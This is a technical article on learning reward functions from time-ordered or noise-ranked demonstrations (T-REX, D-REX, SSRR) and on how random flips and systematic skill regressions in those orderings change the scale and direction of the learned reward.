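# Random and systematic errors in trajectory orderings, and what each does to the learned reward

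## Learning a reward from a learner's improving attempts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the program can get into, and designing a good one is often the hardest part of the job. Few people could write a formula for a well-driven lap, for example, even though most can tell one from a bad lap. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

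Most methods of this kind assume that the person being observed already performs close to optimally. A smaller group of methods observes someone who is still learning and uses the improvement as evidence, assuming that whatever the later attempts have more of than the earlier ones is probably what the learner wants. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, point out that when Stuart Russell introduced the problem of learning a reward from behavior to AI researchers in 1998, he already asked whether an observer could find the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

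### A robot, a cup and a table

Suppose a household robot is learning to carry a full cup of water across a room to a table. Each attempt lasts ten seconds, and a camera takes a snapshot every second. Each snapshot is a *state*, which shows where the robot is, how it is moving, and whether water is leaving the cup. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as speeding up or levelling its hand. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states (and sometimes actions) recorded in one attempt. A *policy* is the robot's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Because chance is involved, a robot following the same policy can spill water on one attempt and not on the next.

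A *reward function* r assigns a number to every state. Say that the true one, which the observer does not know, gives 1 point for each second in which the robot moves towards the table and takes away 2 points for each second in which water spills. A second can count both ways. The *return* of a trajectory τ is the total:

R(τ) = r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s₁₀)

Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 so that early rewards weigh more, but the plain sum is enough here. Reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest expected return. In an early attempt A, the robot moves forward for four seconds and spills for three, for a return of 4 − 6 = −2. In a later attempt B, it moves forward for seven seconds and spills for two, for a return of 7 − 4 = 3. The *reward gap* of the pair, the difference in total true reward between its two trajectories, is 5 in B's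 favour.

### What a ranking adds to a demonstration

If the observer sees only attempt B, presented as expert work, standard inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which no trajectory has a higher return than B. A function that is zero everywhere trivially qualifies, because every trajectory then has a return of 0. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) notes that infinitely many other functions also explain an expert's policy. Researchers have proposed additional principles for choosing among them, but a reward chosen because it makes B look nearly optimal gives a robot little incentive to do better than B.

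Now tell the observer only that B is better than A, written A ≺ B. The learned reward r̂ must then satisfy R̂(A) < R̂(B), where R̂ is the sum of r̂ over a trajectory. The all-zero function would need 0 < 0, so it drops out at once. So does every constant function, as long as the attempts last equally long. (Where lengths differ, a constant can still fit a ranking if the longer attempt always happens to rank higher, which is one reason to compare pieces of equal length.)

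Suppose a candidate reward gives a weight f to each forward second and a weight p to each spilling second. B has three more forward seconds than A and one fewer spilling second, so the comparison requires 3f − p > 0. The true weights, f = 1 and p = −2, satisfy this, but so do f = 1 and p = 2, which would reward the robot for spilling. A second comparison, between two attempts with equal forward time and different amounts of spilling, requires p < 0 and rules out that candidate. Each comparison divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out everything on one side.

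Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved two results about this slicing for rewards that are weighted sums of features. First, a full ranking of policies never leaves a larger set of candidate rewards than knowing only the best policy. Second, if the slices were random, log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) of them would be enough to remove x per cent of the ambiguity, so seven would remove 99 per cent. They add that nobody can draw such random slices in practice. The cup example shows why the figure is optimistic, since a hundred comparisons between attempts that differ only in speed do not narrow down the weight on spilling.

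### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), the algorithm that made the idea work on large problems. Its input is a list of trajectories ranked from worst to best. It needs the states in each trajectory, but not the actions or any scores.

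A dozen trajectories give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for training a neural network. T-REX therefore picks a pair at random, takes a short segment from each trajectory, and labels the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. In the simulated locomotion tasks, the trajectories ran for 1,000 steps and the segments for 50, and the training set held 5,000 pairs of segments. Some of the labels are bound to be wrong, since good attempts have clumsy moments, but Brown and colleagues accepted that noise to get more data. For most of the Atari video games, they also required that the segment from the better game start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. Otherwise, the opening of a good game might be compared with a late stage of a bad one.

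Next, the network reads each state in a segment and outputs a number, the predicted reward. The sum over the segment is its predicted return. T-REX treats the two sums as logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities:

P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) = exp R̂(τⱼ) / [exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R̂(τⱼ) − R̂(τᵢ)]))

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons, assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is the logistic function of the reward gap between them. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Under the model, some labels will contradict the rewards, most often when the two trajectories have similar rewards.

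Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the given labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = − Σ log { exp R̂(τⱼ) / [exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)] },

where the sum runs over all training pairs with the label τᵢ ≺ τⱼ. It is the standard example of a *ranking loss*, a training objective that penalises a reward function for disagreeing with the given comparisons.

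In one comparison from the cup task, the segments last three seconds each. Early in training, the network assigns the states in A's segment rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2, and those in B's segment 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. The label ranks B higher. The model's probability for that label is 1/(1 + e^0.8) = 0.31, so the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 per unit increase in B's total relative to A's. A training step therefore raises the predicted reward of the states in B's segment and lowers it for those in A's. These adjustments cancel for any feature the segments share equally, so the network learns only from the differences between them.

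After many such steps, the predicted returns might be 2.5 for B and 0.5 for A. The probability of the label is then 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the pull is only 0.12. Once the network orders a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has almost no further effect on it.

The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a new policy trains on the fitted reward without access to the true one. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the purpose. In the locomotion tasks they fitted five networks, divided each one's output by its standard deviation, averaged the five, and added a standard penalty for strain on the simulated joints. Because of the division, a learned reward with every value halved would train the same policy.

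With correct rankings, the method's policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, the average score was 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. But the method failed badly in Hero, where the policy scored 0 and the best demonstration 13,235, and with a simulated four-legged robot, which covered 7 units of distance, compared with 55 for the best demonstration. A reward learned from a ranking can therefore fail even when the ranking is correct.

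### The timestamp as judge

Someone normally has to rank the demonstrations, but Brown and colleagues also tested the method without a judge. To get demonstrations, they trained a PPO agent for 500 steps, saved its policy every five steps, and recorded one trajectory from each saved policy. They sorted these trajectories by true return in the main experiments and by timestamp, earliest to latest, in the variant without a judge, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

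*Time-based ordering* ranks a learner's trajectories by when the learner produced them, counting later ones as better. A hundred recorded attempts yield 4,950 comparisons without anyone having to judge them. Brown and colleagues found that it mostly worked about as well as true rankings in their locomotion tests.

What it rests on is an assumption about improvement. In its strict form, for any two attempts the later one has the higher true return:

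if k < l, then R(τₖ) < R(τₗ).

No real learner satisfies that for every pair, and Brown and colleagues claim only that the learner "noisily improves". Jacq and colleagues define one policy as improving on another if its expected return is higher. But the ranking loss compares single attempts, and a better policy can still produce a worse attempt. A timestamp also doesn't depend on what happens in an attempt, whereas even a careless human judge's answer depends on the two attempts being compared. The accuracy of timestamps therefore depends entirely on the learner.

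### Other ways to learn from a learner

Several other methods use a learner's progress, and most replace the assumption that later attempts are better with a more detailed model of how the learner changes.

Jacq and colleagues named the general problem "learning from a learner". They assume that each new policy is a soft policy improvement on the last, meaning that the learner picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's long-run value under the old policy. An observer who knows two such consecutive policies and how the environment responds to actions can solve for the reward, up to changes that leave the best policy the same. Unlike T-REX, this method requires the learner's actions. In three of four simulated control tasks, an agent trained on the recovered reward outperformed the last policy observed. In the fourth, a one-legged hopper, it performed worse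 than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper's frequent early falls caused the method to treat lying on the ground as rewarding.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) object to requiring that the learner improve at every step, because many learning algorithms do not and people make mistakes and slip back. They assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction of the policy gradient, the direction in which expected return rises fastest. A step in that direction can overshoot and lower performance, but the method can still use such a step because it fits the reward to the direction of each change, regardless of whether performance improved. The method must estimate the policies and step sizes from the trajectories, and in the two continuous control tasks Ramponi and colleagues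 left out the first ten learning steps, which they considered too noisy.

Guo and colleagues work with a much simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) had already posed the inverse problem of inferring the payoffs from a human's choices alone. Guo and colleagues assume that the observer knows the learning algorithm and that the learner's regret, the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best option, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They do not assume that each choice is better than the one before. The learner gives up on worse options sooner, so the time at which it abandons an option gives information about how poor that option is.

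*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that low regret alone reveals only the best action. Its counterexample is a learner who always picks the same option, which is equally consistent with all options being equal and with only that option having any value. To recover the full reward, the paper assumes a learner who keeps choosing inferior options at rates that reflect their value. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) instead tries to recover the learner's own estimates of how far each option falls short of the best, since these drive the choices and may differ from the truth.

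Time-based ordering requires much less than all of these, since the observer doesn't need to model the learning algorithm or know the actions or step sizes. But it depends on the order being right. Suppose another pair of segments has predicted returns of 2.5 and 0.5, in agreement with the true reward gap, but the worse attempt came later. The timestamp then produces a *flip*, a comparison whose label contradicts the true reward gap. The loss on the pair is 2.13, where a correct label would give 0.13. The gradient with respect to the difference in predicted returns has magnitude 0.88 and pushes the network in the wrong direction, more than seven times as strongly as the correct label would push it in the right one. One flip among 5,000 comparisons would have little effect, but a learner who has off days, or who gets worse at one thing while improving at another, produces many.

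## How wrong orderings arise and which pairs they affect

Ordering a learner's attempts by time gets some pairs wrong when the learner has an off day or loses a skill, because later attempts are then worse than earlier ones. The two cases affect different pairs, and this difference determines whether the learned reward mostly shrinks or starts to favour the wrong things.

### A flip rate for each pair

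Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for a teacher who compares two trajectories and sometimes gets the answer backwards. It works equally well for timestamps. Let T(A ≺ B) be the probability that an error-free judge ranks B above A, and let N(A, B) be the probability that something then reverses the answer. The label that reaches the observer ranks B above A with probability

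P(A ≺ B) = T(A ≺ B) · [1 − N(A, B)] + T(B ≺ A) · N(A, B).

The first term covers cases in which the judge preferred B and the answer was kept, and the second covers cases in which the judge preferred A and the answer was flipped. If the judge always picks the attempt with the higher true return, T is either 1 or 0, and N is the *flip rate*, the probability of a flip. Li, Kethireddy and Das also allow for a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model and makes mistakes in addition to the flips. For such a judge, at a reward gap of 1, an N of 0.1 raises the share of wrong labels from 27 to 32 per cent.

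The most important thing about N is what it depends on. Under *uniform random error*, N is the same for every pair. This would happen if a fault in the recording software swapped one label in ten, regardless of what the attempts contained. Under *gap-dependent error*, N depends only on the true reward gap and grows as the gap shrinks, so two attempts worth 3.0 and 3.1 points are easier to confuse than two worth 3 and 30. Under *systematic error*, N depends on particular features of the trajectories. If the robot from the cup example has started to spill more, pairs in which the later attempt spills more are mislabelled more often than other pairs, and the wrong labels in those pairs all favour the attempt that spills more.

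Li, Kethireddy and Das use the name feature-dependent noise for every N that varies with the trajectories, and some of their examples don't fit neatly into the categories used here. In one, the teacher confuses attempts that look alike. Such attempts usually earn similar rewards, so this resembles gap-dependent error. But their paper also describes a teacher who overlooks a barely visible football, and two recordings that differ only in where the ball went can have very different rewards. In another example, N depends on how much the two attempts differ in the torque on the robot's joints, which is systematic error. Their "margin-dependent" noise flips the labels of pairs to which the *learned* reward currently assigns similar returns. The affected pairs therefore change during training, whereas gap-dependent error depends on the true gap.

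A teacher asked to compare the same two attempts twice may give different answers, but the timestamps on recorded attempts never change, so the label for a given pair is fixed as either right or wrong. A flip rate of 20 per cent means that ordering by timestamp would be wrong for 20 per cent of the pairs of attempts that the learner might have made at those two points in its training.

### Fluctuation around a rising curve

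The simplest model of an improving learner is a straight line plus noise. Suppose an observer records one attempt at each of 12 checkpoints, the expected return rises by m from one checkpoint to the next, and each attempt deviates from the line by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. Two attempts k checkpoints apart then differ by km on average. Because the two deviations are independent, their variances add, and the difference has a standard deviation of s√2. The ordering is wrong when the difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

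Φ(−km / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With m = 1 and s = 2, an attempt typically strays from the line by two checkpoints' worth of progress:

| Checkpoints apart | Pairs | Probability of a wrong order | Expected wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 36% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 14% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 7 | 4% | 0.3 |
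| 6 to 11 | 21 | under 2% | 0.1 |
| All | 66 | 13% | 8.7 |

Nearly three quarters of the expected errors fall on attempts only one or two checkpoints apart. They also fall on near-ties in the true returns. Take all pairs k checkpoints apart whose true returns differ by d in one direction or the other. Comparing the height of the normal curve at −d with its height at +d gives the share of them that the timestamps get wrong:

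1 / (1 + exp(dkm / s²)).

For neighbouring checkpoints, the flip rate is 44 per cent when the true gap is 1 and 12 per cent when it is 8. At a fixed distance in time, the flip rate is a logistic function of the true gap, the same shape that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

In a small dataset, wrong orderings can cluster, because a random fluctuation in one attempt affects every pair that includes it. If the attempt at checkpoint 8 comes out 4.5 points below the line and the others stay on it, it is worse than the attempts at checkpoints 4, 5, 6 and 7, so four pairs are flipped. Anything else unusual about that attempt also appears in all four pairs. Recording more attempts at each checkpoint reduces the influence of any single one.

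The model also assumes that the fluctuation isn't concentrated in one skill. If a robot's speed improves steadily but its spilling varies widely between attempts, the wrongly ordered pairs will mostly be those where the later attempt spilled more. These errors are partly systematic, even though the robot never lost any ability.

Cutting attempts into short segments, as T-REX does, produces more wrong orderings. A 50-step segment of a 1,000-step attempt contains a twentieth of the steady improvement, but if the fluctuation is independent from one step to the next, its standard deviation shrinks only by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The ratio of m to s therefore falls by the same factor, and the error rate over the 66 pairs of checkpoints rises from 13 to 37 per cent. Real attempts have good and bad stretches that last for many steps, so the true rate would normally lie between those two figures.

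### A lost skill

Without the fluctuation, the robot's return rises by exactly 1 point per checkpoint up to checkpoint 9. From checkpoint 10 onwards, the robot holds the cup less steadily, and the extra spilling lowers the return of each attempt by 4.5 points, while its speed keeps improving as before. This is a *skill regression*, a decline in one skill that the learner had already acquired. The returns are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, then 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5.

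Of the 66 pairs, 27 have one attempt on each side of the drop, and in all 27 the preferred attempt spills more. In 18 of them the label is still correct, because the gain in speed outweighs the extra spilling. The other nine are in the wrong order: checkpoint 10 against checkpoints 6 to 9, checkpoint 11 against 7 to 9, and checkpoint 12 against 8 and 9.

Recording more attempts per checkpoint doesn't help here. With a hundred attempts per checkpoint, each of the nine wrong comparisons becomes 10,000 comparisons, all wrong in the same direction.

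Some declines are temporary. A two-finger typist who switches to touch typing is slower for weeks before becoming faster than ever. Time-based ordering ranks attempts from those weeks above the faster ones from the last days of the old method, so it favours the new method while it is still slower. Once the typist's speed recovers, the ordering correctly ranks later attempts above the old ones, so the wrongly ordered pairs all involve attempts from the slow weeks.

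### How unevenly learners regress

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same parameters, so training it on one thing can damage what it has learned about another. Researchers call this catastrophic interference and had mostly studied it in networks that learn several tasks in turn. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) looked for it within single games in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. Their agent got stuck at a score of about 6,600 in Montezuma's Revenge. They then started a second agent, with its own copy of the parameters, from the position where the first got stuck, and it reached scores of up to 14,500. Across the suite of Atari games, adding a second agent this way raised scores by a median of 25 per cent, whereas doubling the original agent's training time raised them by only 3.3 per cent.

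Fedus and colleagues then divided games into segments by score and trained on one segment at a time. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any segment increased the agent's prediction errors in all the others. In Breakout, one of the games used to test T-REX, training on late segments harmed early ones more than training on early segments harmed late ones. In Pong, training on one segment generally helped in all of them. Larger prediction errors may not mean worse play, so these experiments show how a learner could get worse at one part of a game, but not how often this happens.

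Recent work on language models counts the losses directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints while training models from the Qwen2.5 family on mathematics, and had every checkpoint answer the same questions. One model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, finished with 39.7 per cent of the problems in OlympiadBench correct, although 58.7 per cent had been solved by at least one checkpoint. The difference, 19 per cent of all problems, consists of problems solved at some point and failed at the end. Across models and tests, this share ranged from 6.4 to 56.1 per cent. (The paper's abstract describes the range as a share of the final errors, but by its own definition it is a share of all questions.)

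Much of this looks like fluctuation. Individual problems switch between right and wrong during training, and each checkpoint attempted each problem only once. The highest figures come from GPQA-Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test on which eight random guesses would include a correct answer 90 per cent of the time.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, used repeated attempts instead. They call a problem mastered when all of the model's attempts at it in one training step succeed, and they revisited mastered problems 1,275 times. On 269 of those visits (about 21 per cent), the model got some attempts right and some wrong. Luck could also account for that figure. With their usual eight attempts per visit, a model with a constant 97 per cent chance of solving a problem would fail at least once on 22 per cent of visits.

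The results of their experiment with delays are harder to attribute to chance. They revisited some mastered problems immediately and others after 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps, and the longer the delay, the further the model fell behind on the postponed problems. Immediate revisits also give the model extra practice, which may explain part of the difference. But the training method gives a good reason to expect real losses in performance. It scores each attempt against the average of the other attempts at the same problem, so a problem on which every attempt succeeds produces no update. Updates from harder problems still change the shared parameters.

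A lasting decline should show up in every measurement. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), an agent's skill went through 30 rounds of revision without feedback. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the final version did worse than the original in all 16 full evaluations, averaging a pass rate of 26.7 per cent against 39.9. Single evaluations had standard deviations of 4 to 5 points. Under the normal model used above, a decline of that size would appear as an improvement only about 1 per cent of the time, so an observer who ranked round 30 above the original would nearly always be wrong.

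Such a decline can go unnoticed during training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent that lost about ten points of reward between steps 350 and 500 on tasks that had dropped out of its training. The running training score covered only the tasks still in use, so it did not reflect the loss. Part of the decline had a narrow cause, even though it was equally large in all three collections of tasks and so looked like a general loss of ability. On one collection, the number of attempts that ended in badly formatted or cut-off output rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each of these scored −1. If those attempts would otherwise have earned the average reward, they account for about four of the ten points. If a reward were fitted to this agent's timestamps, malformed output would be more common in the attempts ranked as better.

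*CARVE* (2026), a paper on chip placement, gives the clearest example of a policy losing a single skill. The policy trained on "circle" tasks, then "hallway" tasks, then circle tasks again, and attempted the same 100 circle cases after each stage. It succeeded on 80, then 22, then 75. Between the first and second tests, 61 cases went from success to failure and 3 went from failure to success, so ordering attempts by time would rank the failure above the success in 61 of the 64 cases whose outcome changed. This is close to a worst case because the policy did not practice circle tasks during the middle stage.

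Ordinary training causes milder but still uneven forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 language models before and after a further stage of training, question by question, and subtracted the changes that guessing alone would produce. When base models went through instruction tuning or reasoning training, they improved at mathematics, and forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Some losses in other cases occurred because models no longer answered in the required format, as with the coding agent.

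Chance may determine whether a regression happens. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) continued training twice from the same starting point, on the same batches of spreadsheet tasks, and one run ended at 59.25 per cent accuracy and the other at 50. In the run that got worse, 31 of the 36 tasks lost between two checkpoints involved manipulating individual cells. How disproportionate that is depends on how common such tasks were in the test, and the paper warns that randomness in the evaluation may have contributed. Even if a drop happens by chance, it affects every comparison between attempts from before and after it, so the resulting errors are systematic, unlike those from chance events that affect each attempt separately.

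### Orderings made by adding noise

An observer can avoid the learner's uneven progress by producing its own ordering. Brown and colleagues proposed a way to do this, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), alongside their results on how rankings narrow down the reward. D-REX trains a policy to copy a few unranked demonstrations, then deliberately worsens it by adding noise. At noise level ε, the policy picks a random action with probability ε and its normal action otherwise. D-REX ranks attempts with less noise above those with more, and T-REX fits a reward to this ranking. For the simulated locomotion tasks, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels with five attempts each, which gives 4,750 ranked pairs.

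All the attempts come from one fixed policy, so there is no training run during which a skill could disappear. The ordering still assumes that more noise means worse performance. In tests on two locomotion tasks and seven Atari games, average returns fell almost steadily as noise increased, provided that the copied policy was clearly better than random. Single attempts still scattered around the average, so the learning-curve calculation also applies here, with steps in noise replacing steps in time. Policies trained on the resulting rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the trained policy averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

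Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not the distances between them. With three attempts at low, medium and high noise, and any fixed difference between the best and worst predicted returns, the ranking loss is smallest when the middle return is exactly halfway between the other two. This is because the loss on each pair is a convex function of the difference in predicted return. Noise levels of 0, 50 and 100 per cent therefore lead to the same spacing of predicted returns as levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent, although a policy with 1 per cent noise performs almost as well as one with none.

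Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls as noise increases in five Atari games and five locomotion tasks, and found an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied by task. A fitted sigmoid explained 99.6 per cent of the variation on average, compared with 81.2 per cent for the spacing implied by D-REX. Their method, SSRR, estimates a rough first reward by standard means, uses it to fit the sigmoid for each task, and then trains the final reward to reproduce that curve. In three locomotion tasks, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for D-REX. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, repeat the objection but keep the ranking loss, and use the difference between the two noise levels to weight each pair.

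The criticism concerns only the spacing, but the S-shape also determines where wrong orderings occur. Suppose the expected return falls from about 10 to about 0 as the noise level ε rises, following the sigmoid 10 / (1 + exp(12(ε − 0.5))), and the returns of single attempts vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. Between noise levels of 0 and 0.1, the expected return drops by only 0.06, and the ordering is wrong 48 per cent of the time. Between 0.4 and 0.5, it drops by 2.7, and the ordering is wrong 3 per cent of the time. Equal steps in noise can therefore produce almost worthless labels at the flat ends of the curve and reliable ones in the middle. The same problem arises when a learner's progress levels off, because its late checkpoints have similar expected returns.

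### What an overall error rate leaves out

Researchers usually state error as a single percentage, which shows what share of the labels are wrong but not which ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das, for example, add each of their scripted kinds of noise at the same four rates, from 10 to 40 per cent.

The robot's 12 checkpoints form 66 pairs. If the robot improves steadily but faulty software swaps 13 per cent of the labels at random, 8.7 pairs are wrong on average. The fluctuating robot also produces 8.7 wrong pairs, and the robot that begins to spill produces 9. An observer who knew the true reward gaps could identify the faulty software, because the gap in its wrong pairs averages 4.3 points, the same as in all the pairs. The gaps would not distinguish the other two cases, where the wrong pairs average 1.7 and 1.6 points. To tell those apart, the observer has to look at what happens in the attempts.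 If the fluctuation affects speed and steadiness alike, the later attempt in a wrong pair is sometimes slower and sometimes spills more. In the nine wrong pairs from the robot that begins to spill, the later attempt always spills more and is never slower.

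## What random swaps do to the reward

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and faulty software then swaps the labels at a constant flip rate e. The judge ranks B above A with probability σ(d), where d is the reward gap in B's favour and σ is the logistic function. For the label that reaches the observer, the earlier formula for noisy labels then reduces to

P = e + (1 − 2e)·σ(d).

An observer who doesn't know about the software will fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these labels and look for the gap d′ that would produce P without any swaps. Setting σ(d′) = P and solving gives

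d′ = log[P / (1 − P)] = log{[(1 − e)·exp(d) + e] / [e·exp(d) + 1 − e]}.

This implied gap differs from the true one. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) identify this difference as the source of bias when language models train on flipped comparisons. When the true gap d is small, σ(d) is close to ½ + d/4, so P is close to ½ + (1 − 2e)·d/4 and the implied gap is about (1 − 2e)·d. When d is large, P approaches 1 − e, so the implied gap never exceeds log[(1 − e)/e].

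| True gap | Implied gap, e = 5% | Implied gap, e = 15% | Implied gap, e = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.41 |

At a flip rate of 15 per cent, a gap of 1 shrinks by a third and a gap of 4 shrinks by 59 per cent. P rises only from 0.837 to 0.850 between gaps of 4 and 8, so the labels hardly distinguish a clear win from an overwhelming one.

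A careless judge mostly gets close calls wrong, whereas the software swaps obvious cases as often as any others. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates a careless judge by dividing every gap by a temperature T before applying the logistic function. Doubling T halves every gap, so a judge who used to get a pair right 90 per cent of the time now gets it right 75 per cent of the time. Random flips at a rate of about 19 per cent would lower accuracy on that pair by the same amount. But if the judge used to get a pair right 99 per cent of the time, doubling T leaves 91 per cent of the labels correct, while flips at that same rate leave 81 per cent correct.

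### Gaps that no longer add up

A reward function gives each trajectory a single return, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the true returns of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 4, the A–B and B–C gaps are 2 each and the A–C gap is 4. At a flip rate of 15 per cent, the labels imply gaps of 1.19, 1.19 and 1.64. No reward function can produce all three, because the first two add up to 2.38.

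With unlimited labels spread equally over the three pairs, the ranking loss is then smallest at a compromise where neighbouring returns are 0.98 apart. B is still exactly halfway between A and C, so in this case the learned reward looks like the true one shrunk by half.

That happens because the returns are evenly spaced. If the true returns of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 5, the fitted returns are 0, 0.53 and 1.96. The gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B in the true returns, but only 2.7 times in the fitted returns. The order is still right, because flips at a constant rate do not change the order of the win totals (each trajectory's summed probability of being preferred to the others).

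But even with this mildest kind of error, the change in spacing can affect which policy looks best. Suppose one policy always produces B, while another produces C a quarter of the time and A otherwise. The second has a higher true expected return (1.25 against 1) but a lower one under the fitted returns (0.49 against 0.53), so a robot trained on the learned reward would choose the first.

### Where the scale comes from

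Without errors in the labels, the ranking loss doesn't determine the reward's scale. If a reward function agrees with every label, doubling it doubles every predicted gap and lowers the loss on every pair, as does each further doubling. Long and Servedio (2021) note in *The perils of being unhinged* that the logistic loss has no minimum on any data that a linear function separates perfectly, and they prove that random flips at any rate between 0 and ½ create one. When a label contradicts a large predicted gap, the loss is roughly equal to the gap, so scaling up the reward keeps raising the loss on flipped labels, while the loss on correct labels has less and less room to fall.

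This matters for time-based ordering, which is usually compared with a judge who is always right. If software swaps such a judge's answers at rate e, then P is 1 − e for every pair in which B is better, no matter how much better. The scale of the learned reward then depends on e, not on how large the true rewards are.

For the robot whose return rises steadily over 12 checkpoints, we can fit a reward with a single weight, the number of points it gives for one checkpoint's worth of progress. The average loss over all 66 pairs is smallest at a weight of 1.6 when the flip rate is 1 per cent, 0.33 at 15 per cent and 0.07 at 40 per cent. With no flips, the weight grows as long as training continues. These figures are the same whether the true return rises by 1 point per checkpoint or by 100.

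An experiment with language models shows the same pattern. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping labels in several preference datasets had little effect on the reward models' accuracy but changed how confident their predictions were. Expected calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual share of correct predictions. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, flipping 30 per cent of the labels lowered this error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and the flips reduced the scale of its rewards.

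A high flip rate is hard to distinguish from a small reward. When all the gaps are small, flips at 15 per cent have the same effect as a true reward that is 30 per cent smaller. The two can be told apart only on pairs with large gaps, where flips still produce wrong labels. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) therefore estimates the flip rate and the scale of the reward together, using comparisons held out from reward training. The estimate works only for flip rates below ½, since flipping 85 per cent of the labels and reversing the reward gives the same data as flipping 15 per cent.

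### Why the direction can survive

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the ratios between the weights determine which trade-offs the robot makes. In the cup task, weights of 1 for a forward second and −2 for a spilling second lead to the same choices as weights of 0.5 and −1, because both pairs have the same direction. Flips make the logistic function the wrong formula for turning gaps into probabilities, so one might expect a fit that uses it to get the direction wrong too.

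Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that with unlimited data the fitted weights are a multiple of the true ones if certain conditions hold. The outcome must depend on the features only through their true weighted sum. The loss must be convex, and its expected value must have a proper minimum. At any given value of the true sum, the average of every other weighted sum of the features must also be a linear function of the true sum. Elliptical distributions, such as the normal distribution, meet this last condition.

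The reasoning is short. Let x be the vector of feature differences between two attempts, w* the true weights and z = w*·x the true reward gap. For any other weights w, the last condition lets us split the predicted gap into two parts,

w·x = cz + u,

where c is a constant and u averages zero at every value of z. (There is no constant term, because swapping the two attempts reverses the sign of every difference.) The label depends only on z, so u does nothing to help predict it. And because the loss is convex, adding a fluctuation unrelated to the label can only raise the average loss or leave it unchanged. The weights cw* therefore always do at least as well as w. The best multiple is positive as long as labels are right more often than wrong.

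The argument also holds when the flip rate depends on the reward gap between the two responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who choose the better of two responses with probability σ(β·d), where d is the size of the gap. They guess at random when β = 0, and their error rate approaches zero as β grows. If these are the only errors, the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels exactly, and the learned reward is β times the true one.

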